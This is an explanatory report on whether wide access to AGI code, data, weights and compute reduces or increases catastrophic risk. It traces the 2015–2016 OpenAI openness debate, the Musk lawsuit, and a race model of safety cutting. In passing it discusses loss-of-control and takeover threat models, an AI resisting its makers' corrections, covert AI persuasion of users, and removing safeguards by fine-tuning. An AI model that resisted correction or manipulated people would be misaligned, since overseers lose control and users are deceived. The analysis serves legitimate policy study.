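# Democratising AGI Development: Does Broad Access Reduce or Increase Catastrophic Risk?

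## What can be shared, and the two dangers in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Several large companies are trying to build one, and since about 2015 they have argued with researchers and non-profits over who should have the ideas, code and trained models needed. Some want these open to everyone, while others want a few careful developers to withhold at least part of them. People usually call this a debate about "openness" or "democratising AI", and both terms cover several different things.

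Two people can both believe that AGI could kill a large part of humanity, or permanently take away its say over its own future, and still disagree about how widely to share the ingredients for building it. One worries most that a small group will get AGI first and use it to rule, so she wants the ingredients spread widely enough that no group gets far ahead. The other worries most about somebody careless or malicious. He reasons that the more people hold the ingredients, the more likely it is that one of them is such a person, so he wants few people to have them.

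Both fears were public by 2016. Viktoriya Krakovna wrote in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people feared one company or organisation would create AGI and determine its values, while many others feared what would follow if someone published it. She added that people who work on AI safety disagreed among themselves. In *Transparent AGI* (2016), Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who had campaigned for open development, described complaints about his campaign. Some readers were alarmed at the thought of the general public having AGI designs and code. Others thought openness futile because big companies would buy up any small developer with a good idea. Goertzel replied that not everyone would sell, since some developers are already rich.

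### The building blocks

Developers make today's AI models by writing a training algorithm as source code and running it over an enormous body of data, using a great deal of computing power ("compute"). The run produces weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Skilled people make choices and correct mistakes at every stage. Nobody knows whether AGI will need anything else, but the debate has been about these ingredients.

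How far a developer can share or withhold an ingredient depends on whether it is rival and whether it is excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its holder can stop others from using it. Published ideas are neither. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that anyone who has downloaded a paper can pass it on at almost no cost, even after it is removed from the original website. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Ideas are easier to keep secret before publication, though employees can still take them to new jobs and hackers can steal files.

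Source code is just as easy to copy and reveals more than a research paper, which seldom contains everything needed to repeat the work. Krakovna's example of what papers leave out was the tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training starts. Companies now guard their code closely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counted 95 notable models from 2025, of which 80 were released without their training code and four with code under an open-source licence. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. The list is hand-picked, so these figures describe prominent models, not the whole field.

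Data falls in between, because a dataset costs little to copy, but its owner can keep it private and preparing it takes a lot of human labour. Good human writing is also finite. The Stanford survey cites projections that developers will exhaust the supply between 2026 and 2032, and it finds no definitive evidence that AI-generated text can fully replace it in training large general models.

A model's weights are a file that its developer can keep private or share. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis involving more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) order the developer's options from least to most open. At the closed end, outsiders cannot use the model at all. More open options let them use it through an application, send it requests from their own programs, or pay the company to adapt it for them. Beyond these, they can download the weights, and at the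 fully open end they also get the data and code, free of restrictions. People often call any downloadable model "open source", but most are only "open-weight", because the developer has kept the training data and code private.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined person will find another copy. Developers can also copy much of a closed model's ability through distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" without ever seeing its weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned one of its models on another's reasoning for about $10,000, excluding pre-training. Stealing the weights would be more direct. As of December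 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

Compute is different because it consists of physical machines. Only one developer can use a chip at a time, and whoever possesses the chip can cut off a user's access. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

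However, the companies that use AI chips do not always own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Anthropic about 1.2 million, though both rent nearly all of their hardware. A developer with enough money therefore does not need to own chips, as long as the owners are willing to rent them out.

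Skilled people are also scarce and can't be copied, though they can teach, publish or move to a rival. Governments have few acceptable ways to steer where they go beyond visas and research funding. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates compute high on excludability (how easily others can be denied access), algorithms low, and data, talent and trained models in the middle.

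Training a model takes vast compute, while running a finished copy takes far less. Tse and colleagues note, however, that the largest open-weight models still need substantial hardware and expertise to run and modify, so well-resourced users gain the most from them. A developer that publishes every paper, program and weight file has still not given others the compute to train the next model. Even so, as of mid-2026 the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

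### Open about what?

Krakovna's main proposal was to stop treating openness as a single choice. She thought complete secrecy and complete openness both looked very bad. She divided what a developer knows into technical information, such as papers, data and source code, and strategic information, such as a project's goals, forecasts, timelines and ethics board membership. A company can disclose what it is trying to build and when it expects to succeed without revealing how it plans to build it.

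Within the technical kind, she thought papers and data were both more useful to research than code and less dangerous, because a reader cannot easily reconstruct a working system from them. She thought it extremely unsafe to release all the code needed to run an AGI, especially before thorough testing, because anyone with enough compute could start it, and it might copy itself across the internet. She also thought it would be a mistake to release no code, partly because researchers want the recognition that comes with sharing. Her compromise was to publish the objective function, which specifies the system's goal, and hold back the optimiser, which works out how to achieve it. The public could then check whose values the system served.

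That last idea has aged less well than the rest, because it assumes that somebody has written down the system's aims in a readable place. Developers now train models on vast amounts of text, then reward the answers that people or automatic checks approve. The objective in the code shows what the developers rewarded, but not much about what the model learned from it. The model stores what it learned in its weights, which nobody can read directly.

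Safety methods do not fit neatly on either side of her division. A technique for keeping a model under control is technical, yet a developer can often explain it without much helping a rival build a stronger model. Test results are also hard to classify, because outsiders can learn from them what a system can do but not how it came to do it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom accordingly treats openness as having many dimensions, each a matter of degree.

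Recent practice supports this. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated documents in 2025 explaining how they plan to manage the risks of their most capable models. Stanford HAI records that, over the same period, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withheld the size, amount of training data and training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders could therefore learn more about the companies' safety plans but less about the models those plans covered. Krakovna had also foreseen that nobody outside a company could easily verify how much it was sharing, and she suggested that the leading companies agree on guidelines.

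### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

"Democratisation" causes more trouble than "openness" because it sounds like something nobody could oppose. In *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratization”?*, Elizabeth Seger found companies and commentators using the word for four separate aims. Democratising the use of AI means making it cheap and easy enough for anyone to operate. Democratising its development means letting more people build and adapt systems, through downloadable models or tools that require no programming. Democratising its benefits mostly means spreading the profits through the state, philanthropy or the market. Democratising its governance means giving more people influence over decisions about how AI should be built, used and shared, and by whom.

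The first three mean wider access. Governance is a matter of democratic procedure, which Seger points out often restricts access, as with speed limits, firearms and medicines. If a public voted to keep a dangerous model off the internet, the vote would democratise governance while narrowing access to development.

Her main example is the opposite case. Stability AI made its image generator, Stable Diffusion, available for anyone to download and modify. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, presented this as trusting the community over a "centralized, unelected entity". Both use and development widened considerably. But people could use the program to make damaging fake pictures of real people as well as art, and one company decided for everyone that the trade-off was worth it.

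Tse and colleagues view such releases more favourably. They list decentralised governance among the benefits of open weights, arguing that more people gain real influence over how others develop and evaluate AI. The two positions are compatible because they concern different stages. Many people make their own decisions about a model after its release, but a single developer decides to release it, and no later vote can reverse that decision.

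### Two problems and four paths to catastrophe

Bostrom names two problems that very advanced AI would raise. The control problem is how to build an AI that reliably does what its makers want. The political problem is how to ensure that the people or institutions it empowers use it for the common good. Solving one would not solve the other, because a perfectly obedient AGI would serve a tyrant as well as anyone else, and a team with the best intentions could build a system that it cannot control.

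The arguments about access concern four paths to catastrophe. The most familiar is deliberate misuse, in which someone uses a capable system to carry out an attack, for example by designing a pathogen or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Open weights matter here because users can remove a model's safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further) on harmful examples, and the original developer cannot see them do it.

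In careless development, a developer with no ill will misjudges the control problem and builds a system that does damage on its own. More builders means more chances that one of them is careless, though it may also mean more people able to spot a fault before it does harm. There is little direct evidence on this risk. Tse and colleagues set limits for loss of control in their framework, but they leave it off their list of risks that open release amplifies because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops and releases open models itself.

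A race can lead even a careful developer to accept risks it would otherwise refuse. If rivals are close behind, a team that stops for six months of safety work may lose its lead to one that does not stop. People disagree about whether sharing intensifies the race by bringing competitors level or eases it by making victory worth less.

Domination by a few is the worst form of the political problem. The AI works as intended, and a company, a government or a small group within either uses it to ensure that no one can remove them from power. Researchers have studied this danger less than misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has chapters on cyberattacks, on biological and chemical weapons and on loss of control, but none on the seizure of power by a small group.

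How likely each path is depends partly on whether AGI arrives in a unipolar world, where one actor has a decisive lead in AI, or a multipolar one, where several have comparable power. Bostrom's term "singleton" means a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which might be democratic or tyrannical. A unipolar world is not necessarily a singleton, since a company could have a decisive lead in AI without governing anyone.

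The risks also depend on how fast AI improves. In a hard takeoff, AI goes very quickly from modest ability to ability far beyond any human's, leaving little time to respond. A lead of a few months could then become permanent, and a mistake in controlling the AI might be impossible to correct. A slower rise would give rivals time to catch up and governments time to act.

The offence-defence balance is how much a technology helps attackers relative to defenders. A program that finds software flaws helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to exploit them. Which group gains more depends partly on how quickly repairs reach users. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that finds attackers already have the advantage in biology, with AI perhaps increasing it. The balance can differ between fields, so the same open model could make computer networks safer and an engineered pandemic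 more likely.

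## 2015 to 2016: OpenAI's case for wide distribution and the first objections

OpenAI's founders hoped that sharing AI widely would favour defenders over attackers. Before OpenAI existed, people had argued about that idea on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who worry about AI. One commenter thought secrecy was the real danger, because it would let an organisation with dubious values get far ahead. The commenter argued that well-meaning developers could beat such an organisation by pooling their work. Sharing would also help them recognise each other, the commenter said, because giving away valuable code is a sacrifice and therefore a believable sign of good intentions. Another commenter replied that sharing would make matters worse, because the secretive developers would take everything the open ones published and give nothing back.

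The critic of sharing was less afraid of bad people than of good people making mistakes, which is the control problem. The advocate was more afraid of the political problem, that a machine would work exactly as intended but for somebody else. The argument over OpenAI divided people in the same way.

### Many AIs instead of one

In May 2015 Sam Altman, of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and said it seemed the safest. Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence.

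OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledged funding. In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world.

The version of that announcement now on OpenAI's website says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The phrase originally ended "as is possible safely", according to the press release that Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* on the day it came out. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same wording a day later. The blogger Scott Alexander (2015) quoted the phrase without "safely" in *Should AI Be Open?*, his reply to OpenAI on 17 December, so either OpenAI dropped the word within a week or Alexander left it out.

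Privately, the founders had planned for exceptions. Altman told Musk in June that they would have "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. In public, however, he told the journalist Steven Levy that he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, and that it would be open source and "useable by everyone".

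Levy asked whether this would empower Dr. Evil. Musk said they had debated the question quite a bit, and Altman gave their answer. He said humanity already protects itself from Dr. Evil because most people are good and together can contain the few who are not. He argued that if many people have AIs, the AIs of the decent majority will likewise stop the occasional bad actor. But if one AI is vastly more powerful than all the others, he said, nothing can counteract it if it malfunctions or Dr. Evil gets hold of it.

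For this to work, the AIs must be roughly equal in power, enough decent people must use theirs for defence, and people must be able to control the AIs they have. On control, Musk hoped that AI would develop as an extension of each person, as email and phone apps already are. The article *OpenAI*, in the electronics magazine Elektor, described two approaches to the control problem from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: limit what an AI can do, for instance by keeping it off the internet, or give it human values so that it does not want to do harm. The article treated Musk's hope as a form of the second approach, since an AI that was part of a person would be about as good or bad as that person. But Musk was describing the result he wanted, without a method for achieving it.

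### Alexander's reply

Alexander thought OpenAI was guarding against a smaller danger by creating a larger one. He began with a story in which some far-sighted elites in 1920 worry that the first nation to build an atomic bomb will rule the world. Uranium is rare enough for one country to monopolise, so they look for a bomb that needs none, and they find one that anyone can build from Model T engine parts. If it isn't built exactly right, it blows up the whole hemisphere. To prevent a monopoly, the elites send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

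Alexander then objected to the way Musk, Altman and Levy all talked about who would "use" a superhuman AI, as if it were a microwave. He wrote that if Dr. Evil did manage to control the first superintelligence, people should weep with joy, because any control at all was more than they had a right to expect.

Alexander therefore replaced Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral does not worry about that and wants to finish first. He wins any fair race, because building an AI is quicker without years of testing. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give her a long lead. But if she works out the basic principles of AI and publishes them before pausing to test, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and run them on his supercomputer while she tests.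 Alexander concluded that openness lets the most careless person in the world set the speed of AI research, because anyone can run the latest designs at full power and that person will do it first.

One weakness of the analogy with the Model T bomb is that Dr. Amoral still needs a supercomputer. Publishing code makes the knowledge free, but compute is still scarce, as uranium was in the story before the elites found a way around it.

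Alexander said his argument assumed a hard takeoff and a difficult control problem. He based his case for a hard takeoff on evolution. It took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He imagined a scale of how much evolutionary work went into a brain, on which a cow scores 90, a chimp 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and a modern human 100. Almost all the differences that matter in practice would then fall within a tiny range near the top.

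He also suspected that the last steps depended largely on brain size, which the birth canal limits in humans but nothing similar limits in computers. Once researchers had an AI as clever as a cow, they might reach human level by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by a further tenfold increase. In that case the founders' plan would fail, because people would lose control soon after the first useful AI appeared, before many AIs could settle into a balance.

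The version of *Should AI Be Open?* now on Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, illustrates a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and is building a ring around the sun. So far, AI models have instead improved gradually, over years. Alexander was right that greater size would take researchers a long way, and gradual progress up to now does not rule out a jump later.

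He illustrated the control problem with Google Maps, which still occasionally suggests driving off a cliff after years of work by excellent engineers and use by tens of millions of people. Google can patch Maps, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist a patch, much as people would resist aliens who claimed to have created them and wanted to correct a mistake in their values. Developers would therefore have to find the faults while the AI was still weak. Even then, good behaviour in a weak AI would be poor evidence about a superhuman one, because the superhuman AI would have many more ways to cause trouble. Dr. Good needs time for this work, and she would lose that time if Dr. Amoral had her code.

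Alexander's confidence in the two assumptions varied. In the version on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, he wrote that he thought they described the real world. On his own blog, he only asked what would happen if progress were not slow and control not easy. The argument requires only that the assumptions might be true, because that possibility is already a reason not to publish something that nobody can take back.

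### Is monopoly the lesser danger?

Alexander accepted that, if progress is slow and control is easy, openness stops anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only AI. He thought this benefit too small to justify the risk, and went through what the founders might fear.

Alexander argued that one company's dominance of the AI market might not last, since people had once feared the same of Microsoft before Apple and Google overtook it. AI need not enrich only the rich, because software costs almost nothing to copy, and the wealthy getting better versions would be a far smaller harm than extinction. If a company became too powerful, the government would regulate it or break it up. The government would probably act against any rival that reached a quarter of its strength, so a company could succeed only by rising very suddenly, which would mean a hard takeoff. If the AI also stayed obedient,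 a malicious actor, Alexander's "Dr. Evil", would be a real threat, and researchers should not share their work with him. Even if Google secretly took over the world, Alexander thought rule by its co-founder Larry Page would be far less bad than human extinction, though he would have preferred constitutional government. He added that the United States had once been the only country with nuclear weapons and, after bombing two cities, had mostly failed to press its advantage.

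The historical comparisons are weak. Microsoft sold tools that people used in their own work, whereas AGI could do the work itself, including that of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation every ruler has needed until now. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, partly because the Soviet Union stole the designs, as Alexander himself says, so it is weak evidence of what a state would do with a lasting monopoly. He also relies on the government to restrain companies, but does not list a government that owns the only AGI among his fears.

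His answer about Dr. Evil has a similar gap. If an obedient AI could overpower a state before anyone reacted, researchers would have good reason to keep it from Dr. Evil. But nobody could stop whoever did have it, either.

Alexander was right that extinction is worse than rule by Larry Page, but the choice between openness and secrecy also depends on how much openness changes the chance of either outcome. If someone considers a permanent dictatorship one-tenth as bad as extinction, they should favor secrecy that lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point only if it raises the chance of dictatorship by less than ten points. If they consider the two about equally bad, the limit is about one point. Alexander did not estimate either change, and he had revised his view by 2026.

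### The most careless actor, in numbers

If each of *n* independent actors has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2%, this chance is about 10% with five actors, passes one-half at the 35th, and reaches 64% with 50. For 50 actors to pose the same total risk as five, each would have to be about one-tenth as likely to cause a disaster.

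Real developers vary in how careful they are, and the least careful can account for most of the danger. If 49 developers each had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and one had a 30% chance, the combined risk would be 33%. Without the reckless developer, who corresponds to Alexander's most careless person, it would be under 5%. A larger group is also more likely to include such a developer.

This calculation leaves out the defenders in Altman's argument. He expected most of the actors to work against the bad one, so more actors would also mean more protection. We can include this by assuming that each of the other actors has some independent chance of stopping an incident before it becomes a disaster, while the risk per actor stays at 2%.

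| Chance that each other actor stops an incident | Total risk with 5 actors | Total risk with 50 actors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 64% |
| 1% | 9% | 46% |
| 5% | 8% | 8% |
| 10% | 6% | 0.6% |

If each defender has a 1% chance of success, adding actors is still very dangerous. At 5% it makes almost no difference, and at 10% a world with 50 actors is about eleven times safer than a world with five. Altman and Alexander could therefore agree on everything else and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagreed about this number, which nobody has measured. Alexander's two assumptions are reasons to think it is close to zero, because defenders have no time to act in a hard takeoff and cannot rely on their own AIs if the control problem is unsolved. The number will also differ between threats, depending on the offence-defence balance.

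The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Developers who download the same code also get the same faults. If all 50 run one design that has a 2% chance of a fatal flaw, the total risk is 2%, because they all fail or none does. But the defenders would be running that design as well, so if it is flawed, their AIs would fail just when people needed them. Competition could also lead each developer to take more risk as the number of rivals grows, though shared safety methods could make each of them more careful.

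### Hibbard's defence of transparency

Bill Hibbard answered Alexander in March 2016 with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was behind a petition for transparency about how AI works and what people use it for, including a call for open-source AI. He thought a fast takeoff unlikely. He argued that only a few institutions would have enough compute for the first human-level AI, and that the winner of the race would already be using its compute fairly efficiently, so neither the amount of hardware nor its efficiency could then grow explosively. He also argued that intelligence depends on knowledge, which an AI can gain only as fast as it can interact with the world.

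He also had an answer to the idea of adding another zero. Across mammals whose brains differ ten-thousandfold in volume, any neuron can reach any other in roughly 2.6 steps. Larger brains manage this by having more connections per neuron. If AI works in a similar way, each new neuron takes more resources to add than the last.

Hibbard concluded from this that secret projects would be hard to hide, because they would use so much hardware and have to interact with the world. Open code might help Dr. Evil or Dr. Amoral start one, but governments could use AI to help find it, and then stop it. He expected them to do so if public opinion was overwhelmingly against secret projects.

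Hibbard's prediction about compute has held up well, since a handful of companies now own most of it. His claim about efficiency is less secure, because a system can be efficient enough to win a race and still have much room for improvement. His plan for detection depends on governments wanting to look, and they could monitor hardware, as the plan requires, whether or not anyone published code.

If Hibbard was right about compute, the careless-actor calculation also changes, because open code would not produce 50 builders of AGI if only five could afford the machines. But there would also be few defenders of equal strength. Hibbard accepted this. He did not expect many equal AIs even in a slow takeoff, because the first ones would earn money to buy more intelligence, and then earn more. He expected a few large AIs to shape the world and wanted transparency so that the public could oversee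 them.

Hibbard's greatest fear was that future AIs would manipulate people by slipping persuasion into ordinary conversation without anyone noticing. Companies already offered free internet services and charged clients who wanted to influence the users. Alexander trusted the government to regulate such abuses, but Hibbard thought AI was so complex that companies would easily capture their regulators. He compared the problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which trade secrecy had let the company lie about what its emissions software did. He also asked how we know that Dr. Good really is good.

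Alexander's essay doesn't answer that question, because he defined Dr. Good as trustworthy. Open code answers it only in part. An engineer can find cheating in emissions software by reading the code, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, so publishing them would not expose a hidden purpose. Hibbard also hoped that the best developers would refuse to work on secret projects, and he pointed to Google DeepMind's open-source releases as a sign of this, but by 2025 most prominent models came without their training code.

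### OpenAI's private answer

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's founders through Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of its competitor DeepMind, who sent Musk a link on 2 January 2016. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the risk to the world, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Earlier releases of the email hid Hassabis's name, but it appears in the 2026 trial exhibit reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

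Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within an hour. Sutskever accurately summarised Alexander's argument that if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous who has an "overwhelming amount of hardware". Without disputing this, he wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

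Altman had told Levy that everyone would get the technology itself, whereas Sutskever was promising only its benefits. In Elizabeth Seger's terms, Sutskever had given up democratising AI development but kept the aim of democratising AI's benefits. The argument that many AIs would restrain a bad one no longer holds after this change, because people who receive a share of the gains, or who use a service that OpenAI controls, have no comparable AI with which to restrain OpenAI.

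In March 2016 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, drafted a reply to a *Wired* fact-checker who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that this was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He also wrote that many agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check, though he admitted that OpenAI did not have all the answers. He sent the draft to Musk, who said it "sounds good". Brockman did not explain how others would match OpenAI's abilities if it withheld its most powerful work. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that it expected to publish less in the future.

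The founders' fear of a single owner also focused on DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". By 2017 Hibbard's question about Dr. Good had come up inside OpenAI. Brockman and Sutskever had a similar worry about Musk, who wanted control of OpenAI, and warned him against creating a structure in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

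### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, founded a rival AI company in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024. In reply, OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's email and said Musk had understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The passage quoted in the post stopped just before Sutskever's remark that sharing everything was right for the present.

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports his claim that he gave it on two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would stay a non-profit. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear, and her order, which FindLaw reproduces, sent Musk's claims of fraud and breach of charitable trust against OpenAI to trial.

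At the trial in Oakland, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that there was no record of a promise to open-source everything or to remain a non-profit forever. He said that Musk had wanted a for-profit company with himself as majority owner, and had cared most about beating Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Savitt also confronted Musk with the "Yup" email and asked whether Musk's own company had open-sourced the advanced versions of its AI model, Grok. "No, but it will," Musk answered, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a live report of the trial.

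The emails support OpenAI on this point. Musk agreed in June 2015, and twice more in early 2016, that OpenAI might hold some work back. The emails also make Altman's public promise that everyone would get everything look less than candid, because he had privately proposed to keep deciding what to release.

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the jury had not ruled on the merits of his complaint, so the court never settled whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS reported. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the lateness of the suit was a question of fact and,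 as DW quoted her, there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer.

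## A model of the race: when shared knowledge makes teams cut safety

In Scott Alexander's story, Dr. Good tests her AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral beats her because he hardly tests his at all. A real Dr. Good would expect this. She might test a little less because she thinks a fairly risky AI of hers is better than a very risky one of his, and he might then cut back further. How much testing they cut depends on how close they are in the race and how much each would mind losing.

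*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled this problem mathematically two years before OpenAI was founded. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford University, issued it as a report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Openness can change most of the quantities in the model, including how far apart the teams are, how many there are and what they know about each other, although the paper is not mainly about openness.

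### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winning team switches on its AI, which works with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

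For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.4. The chance of disaster is then 70%, but it would have been 40% if the first team had won.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high without hatred, as it is for a company that would go bankrupt if it came second, or a government that expects a winning rival to dominate it.

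Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Since safety only ranges from 0 to 1, *µ* determines how much capability matters compared with cutting safety. When *µ* is small, the teams are about equally capable and the least careful one wins. With a large *µ*, a weak team often cannot catch up even by dropping every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could gain by changing only its own. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others.

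### What the teams know

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. With no information, a team does not know even its own capability. A laboratory could be in this position if it knew exactly what staff and computers it had but not how hard AI is to build. Each of *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *es* more to it than letting a rival win. But lowering safety also makes the victories it would have had anyway more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ*/(*en*) is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

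With private information, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams take more care because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams take more risks.

With public information, every team knows every other team's capability. The strongest team always wins, and its safety is *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *d* is its lead over the second team.

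At an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have:

| Importance of skill (*µ*) | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

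The risk is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". Whether private or public information is worse depends on *µ*, which measures how much skill matters. Under private information, the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as *µ* grows. Under public information, the winner is dangerous whenever the second team is close behind, and this can easily happen even when both teams are strong.

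Adding teams usually raises the risk. Under public information, this is because the average gap between the top two of *n* teams is *µ*/(*n* + 1), which is half as large with five teams as with two. The exception is private information with a large *µ*, where five teams are slightly safer than two because the best of five is seldom weak.

### Two teams that can see each other

The public-information result matters most for openness, and it is easy to derive for two teams. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the second team must make up the gap *d* by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, and its AI will then work with about that probability. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which the second team values at (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team does better by overtaking if *s* − *d* is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* is more than *d*/*e*.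 The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that gives the second team no reason to overtake.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team could win only by dropping its safety to 0.2. Winning that way would be worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (half of 0.4), so it has no reason to try.

If the leader publishes enough of its work to reduce its lead to 0.05, its safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%, even though neither team has become less skilled or more reckless by temperament. But if the teams also agree to share the benefits of AI, and enmity falls to 0.1 as a result, safety rises to 0.5 and the risk is 50%, which is lower than at the start. Because the lead fell to a quarter of its original size, the whole arrangement reduces risk only if enmity falls to less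 than a quarter of its original level, or below 0.125.

Armstrong and colleagues list "sharing technologies or discoveries" as one way to build trust and so reduce enmity. They do not mention that sharing could also narrow the lead.

The formula gives a safer result when the leader keeps its technology to itself but shares the benefits, which is close to the position Ilya Sutskever took privately in 2016. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.1, the leader can take full safety precautions and still stay ahead. But the second team decides whether to overtake, so it has to believe the leader's promise to share, and nobody may be able to enforce that promise against a winner that has AGI.

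### Giving technology away and revealing who is ahead

People arguing about openness often fail to distinguish giving rivals technology from revealing how capable each team is. Giving rivals technology raises their capability, while revealing capabilities leaves them unchanged but may change how teams behave. Bill Hibbard's 2016 defence of transparency, for instance, grouped open-source code with public knowledge of how companies use AI. In 2017, Bostrom treated openness about capabilities separately from openness about code and science.

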